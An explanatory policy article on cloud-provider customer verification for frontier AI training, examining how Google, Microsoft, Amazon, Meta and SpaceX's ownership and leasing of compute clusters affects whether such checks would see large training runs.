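# When the cloud provider is also the AI developer: customer verification and frontier training on company-owned computers

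## Why would anyone ask a cloud company to verify its AI customers?

Customer verification for cloud computing is a proposed way of overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that rent out computing power on a very large scale would identify their biggest AI customers, record how much computing power they use, and report some of them to a government. The idea comes from banking, where such checks are called "know your customer", or KYC. It appeals to policymakers because training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, and most organisations that want so many have to rent them. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI train large models on computers they own, so there may be no customer to check. How much that matters depends on what the checks are meant to achieve.

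### Compute, and who owns it

*Compute* means computing power. A developer first uses it for a *training run*, during which a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. It later uses compute to run the finished model for users, which engineers call *inference*. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions, far too many for ordinary processors to do quickly. Developers therefore use *accelerators*, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known; Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. For a large run, engineers network thousands of accelerators into a *cluster* that works on a single job, and they put the cluster in a data centre that can power and cool it.

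Such a data centre costs so much that many developers rent computing power instead. The US standards agency NIST uses the term *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS) when a customer obtains processing, storage and networks from a provider and runs its own software on them. The provider maintains the hardware and charges for its use. Companies that operate data centres at the largest scale are called *hyperscalers*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Meta as hyperscalers, though Meta keeps most of its compute for itself.

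Leading AI developers differ a lot in how much hardware they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that have huge numbers of chips. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, built data centres for its own models and has begun renting some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, so Google now rents computing power both to AI developers and from one. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

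### How large is a training run?

Engineers measure a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run states its size. FLOP/s, with the "per second", is a speed. The two are as easy to confuse as miles and miles per hour, and some rules set limits on one while others set limits on the other. A simple formula connects them:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

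Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips often have to wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

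100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

We call this *the example run*. It exceeds 10^26 FLOP (a one with 26 zeros), the threshold that several rules use to identify the largest training runs. It is also about thirty times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers. A single chip would need nearly 25,000 years to do the same work.

The inputs are all realistic. The European Commission (2025), which gives the same formula in its guidelines for AI developers, puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s, just short of 10^15. Erben and colleagues report that leading runs usually last two to four months, and that xAI's Memphis site became the first to reach 100,000 H100s in July 2024. The result also holds at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, with a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Number format matters more. Accelerators typically run about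 twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the same chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days if their utilisation stayed the same.

For comparison, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolating the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The example run is smaller than that, but it is still the work of a *frontier developer*, a company training at or near the highest current capability.

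A second way to calculate the total needs no information about chips. For most language models, the compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens would match the example run. But developers tend to treat the size of their models and datasets as trade secrets. The number of chips and the hours of use are much less sensitive, and when the developer rents the chips, both appear on the invoice. A cloud company can therefore estimate how large a customer's training run could be without looking at the customer's code or data, and the case for involving cloud companies in oversight rests largely on this.

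### From bank accounts to chip-hours

When a company first opens an account at an American bank, the bank must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it, for a total of one to five people. According to the *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, the bank must also understand what the account is for, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. It may rely on what the customer's representative says about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, it may also skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless something looks wrong.

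In 2023 Microsoft proposed applying this principle to AI. Its policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* called for licences for the data centres behind the most capable models, and suggested that their operators report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Later that year Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They used "compute provider" mainly to mean a cloud company.

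Egan and Heim had two problems in mind. The first was that the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, and no law required an American cloud company to find out who was renting them. The second was domestic safety. If future models might help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, the government would want to know who was training them, and it had no independent way to find out. Egan and Heim argued against simply banning Chinese customers, which they thought would push business to rival suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip can't be recalled once it has left the country.

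The scheme starts with a threshold in total FLOP, initially set at about the level of GPT-4 so that it would cover only a handful of customers. Government and industry would revisit the figure regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and would only have to add up each customer's use. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the example run would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after about 23, and would cross the threshold on day 29. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. In practice the provider would know long before then, since nobody obtains 100,000 networked accelerators without negotiating with a sales team. The count is rough, because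 developers also use rented chips for trial runs and refinements, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times what the training itself takes.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the identity and nationality of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would check these details against government registers, ask in outline what the compute was for, and keep a record of every customer it accepted or refused. It would report to the government any customer that fitted an official "high-risk" profile. A place on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source could count towards that profile. So could a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day typically need. That criterion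 does not depend on who the customer is, so a respectable American laboratory with an unusually ambitious plan would meet it.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from the banks' experience. American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise spread its work over several cloud companies, each of which would see only a part below the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to prevent this, though they concede that US antitrust law might be an obstacle. Structuring is probably harder with chips than with cash, since a large run works best on one cluster with very fast internal connections, and splitting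 it up makes it slower and more expensive.

Two further limits are harder to overcome. A provider can ask what the compute is for but cannot easily confirm the answer. And a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers will also miss small, specialised models that could still help with, for example, designing toxic chemicals. Egan and Heim accept the second limit and leave such models to other safeguards. They are optimistic about cost. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but banks have to check millions of customers, while this scheme would require companies as large as Amazon and Microsoft to check only a few.

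### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others, proposes that cloud companies act as general-purpose intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers on a government's behalf. Heim and colleagues start from the problem that, when rules apply directly to developers, regulators mostly have to believe what the developers tell them, whereas a cloud provider has its own evidence. They intend the provider's role to add to developers' duties rather than replace them, and they divide it into four parts.

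**Securing** means protecting the model from theft. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. Providers already supply locks, guards, firewalls and up-to-date hardware. Heim and colleagues judge these adequate against opportunists if the customer does its part, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

**Record keeping** is the easiest of the four, because providers already hold most of the data for billing and maintenance. If a model later caused serious harm, the records could help investigators find out who trained it and where. Record keeping is separate from reporting, so a provider might store usage data for years and hand it over only when a law or warrant required it, while a very large training run might call for an immediate report.

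**Verifying** takes active work. The provider checks the customer's identity, but it can also check how much compute a job has used and what kind of job it is. It can estimate the compute with the formula given earlier. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations in 90 days would require around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, while the formula gives only about 38,000 at a peak of 10^15, so a regulator would want everyone to use the same assumptions. Frontier training should be recognisable because it uses tens of thousands of accelerators at a steady rate, with distinctive traffic among them and little with the outside world. In one line of research, software learned to distinguish AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, in tidier conditions than those of a commercial data centre, and a 5% error rate is high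 if each mistake could lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer. The provider can't see finer details, such as which data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless it inspects the customer's code. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware features will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

**Enforcing** means limiting or refusing access. A provider could withhold the chips for the example run until the customer showed that it had notified the government, or it could slow down or suspend a suspicious job while someone looked into it. Closing an account is technically easy, but blocking a single model while leaving the rest of the account alone currently requires looking at the customer's code or data.

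Parts of this programme had reached official drafts by the time the paper appeared, including a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. In every version, the provider and the customer are separate parties, and the provider has something to learn about the customer and can refuse to serve it. Egan and Heim noted that large technology companies also use AI compute internally. Heim and colleagues noted that such a company might label its own training an internal matter and never identify itself as a customer.

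## How much frontier training do Google, Microsoft and Amazon do on their own computers?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the three largest public cloud businesses, and each also trains large AI models. Google almost certainly does the most frontier training on its own computers. Its Gemini models rank among the best in the world, and it trains them on chips it designs and owns. Amazon also trains its Nova models on its own hardware, while Microsoft uses both owned and rented chips. So far, Amazon and Microsoft matter more as hosts for other developers than as developers. None of the three publishes enough information to calculate its total training in FLOP, though outsiders can narrow the range.

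### Google and Gemini

Google's latest models belong to the Gemini 4 family. Google announced general access to Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed two weeks later, and Kavukcuoglu presented it as Google's best model so far (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google opened it to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first overall in late October. Three weeks later it ranked a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google is therefore either in the lead or a few weeks behind.

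Developers usually publish a *model card* with each model, a short document about how they built and tested it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names Google's TPUs as the training hardware. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the fullest account of a Gemini training run, though for an older model. Engineers used several *pods* of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data centre. A pod is a group of TPUs with such fast connections that it works as a single supercomputer. The pods trained in parallel on different parts of the data and combined their results at each step before continuing. If some chips failed, the others carried on at about 97% of normal speed after an interruption that lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more previously.

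Four Google engineers, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that the whole run had a "goodput" of 93%, meaning it lost only 7% of its potential progress to failures and recovery. Egan and Heim had expected a developer to lose speed by splitting a run between cloud companies. Google shows that a single company can at least split one between its own buildings. The 93% doesn't show how much speed Google lost by doing so, because goodput counts time lost to faults but not any slowdown from sending data over longer distances.

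Neither account gives the number of pods, which matters a great deal. The table applies the formula from the previous section to one pod of TPU v5p chips and one pod of Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025. The chip counts and peak speeds come from Jouppi and colleagues. The table also assumes 90 days of 16-bit calculations at 40% utilisation, as in the example run.

| | TPU v5p pod | Ironwood pod |
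|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Peak speed, FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^18 | 21.3 × 10^18 |
| Total after 90 days, FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Whole pods needed to pass 10^26 FLOP | 8 | 2 |
| Whole pods needed for the example run | 25 | 5 |

On these assumptions, a single v5p pod is enough to pass the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Whether Gemini 2.5 passed 10^26 depends on how many pods "several" means. Two pods would have produced about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and ten pods about 1.3 × 10^26. Two Ironwood pods are enough to pass 10^26, and they are a tiny part of what Google owns.

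Even less is public about the scale of Gemini 4. In July 2026 Google called it its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. On an earnings call that month, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the next frontier models would need "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. Argon came out less than three months later. If Argon came from that run, the pre-training probably lasted no more than about three months, unless it began well before Google mentioned it. That gives a rough value for one term of the formula, but the number of chips is still unknown, and "most ambitious" could describe a run twice as large as the last one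 or ten times as large.

Model cards don't always fill such gaps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for hardware details. On 23 November 2026, the company's index, *Model cards*, listed Argon but not Carbon or Neon, although Carbon had been on general release for almost two weeks.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft calls its in-house models MAI, after its Microsoft AI division. When it previewed the language model MAI-1 in August 2025, it said it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, but didn't say for how long. Training for 90 days at 40% utilisation would use 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and 60 days at 20% would use 1.6 × 10^25. Both totals exceed the European threshold and fall well short of 10^26. But the chip count is more than a year old, and Microsoft has since arranged much more computing power for the same team.

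Amazon's main family of models is Nova. It also offers Ergo, an *open-weight* model, which means that anyone can download its parameters.

Amazon's December 2024 technical report on the first Nova models lists three accelerators: Amazon's own Trainium1 and Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Nova team used the Nvidia chips in two standard types of machine that Amazon rents to the public, so in technical terms the team looked much like a customer of Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't give the number of chips, so it isn't possible to estimate the total FLOP, even roughly.

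### Who owns the chips?

The companies' total hardware is easier to estimate than the computing used in any one training run, because it can be estimated from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates those sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, and compares the result with what each company reports spending on buildings and equipment. For 2025 it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It then attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, and runs a simulation many times with different inputs to see how much the estimates vary.

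The method works better for Microsoft and Meta than for Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their total spending is a useful check. Total spending is less useful for Amazon and Google because Amazon's includes warehouses and Google's includes data centres full of TPUs. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google equal shares of Nvidia's sales partly because it has no firm basis for separating them. It considers a share of 5% or less, or one as high as 15%, unlikely for either company.

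Counting every TPU as Google's was reasonable for 2025 but is less so now, because some belong to Google's customers. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that sales of complete TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. An estimate of Google's own stock has to subtract the TPUs that customers own.

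Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Google owned about a quarter of that computing power, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company. But chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of the year, including about 4 million of Google's. If it takes six months, the worldwide total was about 12 million.

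This uncertainty also affects estimates of who uses the chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the larger world total and 14% of the smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. It adds roughly 15% for the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, and concludes that all five probably used less than half. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. They are also nearly a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025.

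### Owning chips, using them and training on them

A company's own AI models may use only part of its stock of chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Gemini for businesses. The other half covers Google DeepMind's work and older kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements. DeepMind's models therefore use more than half of the total only if running Gemini in Google Cloud takes more compute than the older kinds of AI. Epoch AI guesses that it takes less, and so estimates DeepMind's share at slightly below half.

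Half of 4 million is 2 million H100-equivalents, which is not far above OpenAI's 1.7 million. Epoch AI isn't sure that DeepMind had more than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Google's large lead in hardware mostly reflects its other businesses.

Training takes up only part of those 2 million chips, which are also used to answer users' questions, run small experiments and refine models after the main run. No public figure separates these uses at Google, but the formula gives an upper limit. If DeepMind had used all 2 million chips for one run lasting 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times as much as the example run. The real figure must be well below that, because Gemini stayed online throughout and a single run can only use chips with fast enough connections between them. The example run would have needed just 5% of DeepMind's chips, or 2.5% of those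 that Google had running. A company of this size could therefore start a run above 10^26 FLOP without any visible change in how many chips it owns.

Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's in-house frontier work, and that both teams may have a great deal of compute. It is also unclear how to classify the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft sells access to these models, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and at most 50%, while counting it as Microsoft's would make Microsoft look like a much larger developer than it is.

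### Hyperscalers that rent, and hyperscalers that host

Microsoft also rents computing capacity from other companies. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Nebius, an AI cloud company, worth $17.4 billion, which could rise to $19.4 billion. Hayden (2025) reports in *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads* that the capacity is for Microsoft's internal AI team to develop models. Most of it is in a new 300-megawatt data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. OpenAI's data centres had 1,900 megawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and at the same ratio Vineland could hold about 270,000. That is about eighteen times the number of chips Microsoft reported for MAI-1, and enough to complete the example run in about five weeks.

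Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, has several reasons to rent from Nebius, a much smaller one. Hayden, an analyst at the consultancy ABI Research, points out that most of the hyperscalers' existing data centres were not designed for frontier training. Electricity is scarce and new buildings take years, while a specialist may have a suitable site almost ready. Renting also means that the specialist bears the loss when the chips lose their value. Some of Microsoft's own model development therefore has an outside provider, and under a customer-verification rule Nebius would check Microsoft.

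Amazon's best-known AI site, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, serves Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Amazon's Nova. At the end of 2025, the campus held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents in total, so the campus may have supplied up to half. Amazon has a customer to verify at Rainier, but not when it trains Nova on its own machines.

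OpenAI and Anthropic now use computers from several companies. OpenAI started with Microsoft as its main host, then signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google, each by several gigawatts over multiple years. It added CoreWeave the same month and later took over a whole data centre from xAI. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and rents other TPUs to Anthropic, whose latest model ranks above Google's.

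Some arrangements involve three companies. Hayden describes an agreement in which CoreWeave supplies infrastructure to OpenAI through Google's cloud platform. CoreWeave operates the hardware, and Google has the contract with OpenAI. If an official asked CoreWeave for its largest customers, CoreWeave might name Google, and the official would still have to ask Google who was using the chips.

### What the companies keep to themselves

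None of the three companies has published every input to the formula for a training run. Google has published the type of chip used for Gemini 2.5 and the size of each pod. Microsoft has published the type and number of chips used for MAI-1. Amazon has published only the types of chip used for the first Nova models. None of them publishes how it splits its compute between training and serving users. Microsoft and Amazon also haven't published how much compute their in-house teams receive.

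Outsiders know more about OpenAI, which disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rented at the end of each year: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, and checked the result against press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The two methods roughly agreed. The spending check isn't possible when DeepMind trains a model on Google's TPUs, because no outside company bills for the computing.

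## What changes when a developer owns clusters but has no public cloud business?

Some developers own huge clusters without running a public cloud, a service where any business can open an account and rent a computer. Meta and xAI used to be the clearest examples. They relied on *self-supply*, which means training on computers that the developer or its corporate group owns or operates. But SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and began leasing its clusters to other AI developers in May. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Meta already rents extra capacity from other companies, and it confirmed in July that it was exploring a business similar to SpaceX's.

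One company can therefore use the computers in one building itself and rent those in the next to a paying customer. For customer verification, the contract for each cluster matters more than the kind of company that owns it.

### The Colossus data centres

SpaceX trains its Grok models at two sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 occupies a former factory in the city, and Colossus 2 consists of several data centres in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In its *S-1/A*, a June 2026 amendment to its May IPO prospectus, SpaceX put the two sites' combined compute power at about 1.0 gigawatt, roughly half of what OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. It planned to add another 400 megawatts at Colossus 2.

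SpaceX had the first cluster at Colossus 1 running in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91. It puts the industry norm for a new 100-megawatt data centre at about two years. If a government updated a register of large clusters once a year, a site built this quickly could open and finish a frontier training run before it appeared on the register.

Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including about 300,000 at Colossus 1. SpaceX is aiming for around 1.4 million at Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 1 could complete the example run in 30 days, and Colossus 2 at its planned size could do it in less than a week. Both figures assume a whole site can work efficiently on one job, which proved difficult at Colossus 1.

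xAI did not always supply itself. It trained Grok 2 on chips that belonged to Oracle, so at that point it was an ordinary cloud customer. It trained Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, at Colossus 1, so xAI had an outside provider until shortly before it crossed that threshold. In June 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

A developer may not fully own the clusters it controls. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, although Epoch AI attributes the whole site to xAI for simplicity. SpaceX runs the machines and decides what they do, so an official who looked up the legal owners might find investors who know little about the models.

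### SpaceX's tenants

SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published on 6 May, was the first public sign of the new business. The partnership gave Anthropic access to Colossus 1, which then had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs of several generations.

Two weeks later, the original prospectus disclosed the terms, which Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, which Willison had at first believed xAI was keeping for its own work. He added a correction in June.

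By September, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and its filing put the maximum value of its contract with SpaceX at $84.5 billion, according to a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The terms in SpaceX's prospectus add up to only about half of that, so Anthropic may be able to rent much more than the first announcement suggested. The public knows this much largely because both companies filed to sell shares to the public in the same year, whereas two private companies could have kept the terms secret.

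Google signed its own contract on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, with a reduced rate during the build-up (虎嗅网, *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元*, 2026). Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days at 40% utilisation.

The two contracts together bring in about $6.5 billion a quarter at full price. SpaceX's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, so Udinmwen's "more than half" is easy to believe. SpaceX still doesn't run a public cloud in the usual sense. It says in its prospectus that it intends to sell capacity to "a limited number of third party customers". A rule that applied only to services open to the general public might therefore miss one of the industry's largest sellers of computing capacity.

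It is less clear how much frontier training SpaceX will keep doing for itself. Its AI business spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX's finance chief has said the company isn't giving up on Grok. But 虎嗅网 reports that by mid-May fewer than five people remained on xAI's pre-training team, down from more than 20 a year earlier. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares the company to a property trust that earns its income from rent. If he is right, SpaceX will matter more to oversight as a provider than as a developer.

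### Meta as owner, tenant and possible landlord

Meta comes closer to supplying all its own compute. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. Meta uses many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Outside estimates from mid-2025 were that about half of Meta's compute went to that work and half to frontier AI, and Meta has since moved towards frontier AI. Even with an equal split, the example run would need less than a tenth of the compute used for frontier AI.

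Meta has published an unusually full account of one large training run. It trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 of its own H100s. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported total. At 40% utilisation, this would take 16,000 H100s about ten weeks. The run exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but stayed below 10^26.

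Meta's newer sites are much larger. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Prometheus and Hyperion. He expected Prometheus, a cluster of about one gigawatt in Ohio, to open in 2026. Meta designed Hyperion, in Louisiana, to grow to as much as five gigawatts over several years. If Prometheus had the same computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's data centres did in 2025, it would hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, nine times as many as the example run requires.

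Meta still didn't have enough computing power of its own, and in late 2025 it began signing large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) describes Meta as a key customer of both CoreWeave and Nebius. Under those contracts, the provider could record Meta's chip-hours as it could any other customer's.

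On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare capacity (covered in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). The plans were still in development and could change.

PYMNTS's *Meta Plans Cloud Business to Take on Big Tech Rivals* (2026) reports that Meta planned to sell access to AI models as well as computing power. The difference matters for verification because customers can train a model on computing power they buy, while those who buy access to a finished model mostly send it questions and get answers from machines Meta runs. Only selling computing power would clearly make Meta a compute provider in the sense that Egan and Heim had in mind.

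On the day of the Bloomberg report, shares in CoreWeave fell 10.8% and shares in Nebius fell 12.4%, partly because investors thought Meta might spend less with them. If Meta moved that work back to its own buildings, there would no longer be an outside record of it. Meta could then have more customers to verify, with fewer outside companies able to check its own work.

### Building a verification process from nothing

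Egan and Heim's scheme relies on the contracts, bills and compliance staff that cloud companies already have. Meta needs none of this to train its own models. It presumably tracks which teams use its chips, since its researchers and its advertising systems both use them, but no team has to prove its identity or explain its use of the chips to anyone outside the company. A law that only required Meta to verify its customers would not affect Meta's own training unless it counted internal teams as customers.

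The table sets out the arrangements described so far.

| Computers | Developer using them | Outside company that could check the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips, for Grok 2 | xAI | Oracle |
| Colossus 1, before the lease | xAI | None |
| Colossus 1, after the lease | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| Colossus 2, for Grok 5 | SpaceX | None |
| Colossus 2, leased part | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| GPUs in the June contract | Google | SpaceX |
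| Meta's own clusters | Meta | None |
| Clusters Meta rents | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave or Nebius |

An owner that signs its first lease becomes a provider before it has established the usual practices of one. Identifying the customer is the easy part, since SpaceX's two very large tenants are known throughout the industry. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described his own vetting of Anthropic. After spending time with its team, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. A verification rule would require a more repeatable process, including usage records, a contact for the regulator and staff with the authority to suspend a tenant.

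Suspending a customer like Anthropic would be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic pays it more in a month than the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI business earned in the first quarter of 2026. The two companies also sell competing models, so Anthropic has good reason to limit what SpaceX can learn about its work. Amazon and Google face the same conflict when they host Anthropic, but they have years of practice keeping customers' data away from their own product teams.

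### Colossus 1 before and after the lease

A customer-verification rule would have produced no report while xAI trained Grok 3 on its own cluster, Colossus 1, because xAI had no customer to identify.

SpaceX had planned to join Colossus 1 to two other campuses and train its most advanced models on all three. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) and *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026) both summarise what Bloomberg's sources said about why this failed. The other campuses were more than ten miles away, and data took too long to travel between them over ageing network equipment. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chips, and when machines have to stay in step, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than repairing it. Musk gave a shorter but compatible explanation, saying that training had already moved to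 Colossus 2 before he agreed to the lease. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre, so distance alone doesn't rule out training across sites, but SpaceX's trouble suggests that buying the chips isn't enough to make it work.

After the lease, SpaceX could tell a regulator who was using Colossus 1, when that use started and how many chip-hours it had taken. If Anthropic used the whole site, its total would pass 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilisation, or in less than three weeks at 20%. Under a scheme that only adds up chip-hours, Anthropic would trigger every warning within its first month.

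Yet Anthropic may not be training anything there. SpaceXAI announced that Anthropic would use the capacity to improve its service for paying Claude subscribers, which is inference rather than training. Alderson describes how Anthropic had been restricting these subscribers at busy times of day because it was short of computing power. The provider could probably tell inference from a large training run by the traffic between the chips, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but not with a simple meter. So the rule would have produced no reports while xAI was training a record-breaking model at Colossus 1, and would start producing them once the site had switched, as far as anyone outside knows, to answering subscribers' questions.

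The reports could also stop again if SpaceX took the capacity back, which Musk has said it might need to do if computing power becomes very scarce. The contract requires only 90 days' notice, the same length as the example run. The regulator would then lose its source of information about the chips, even though they would still be in the same place.

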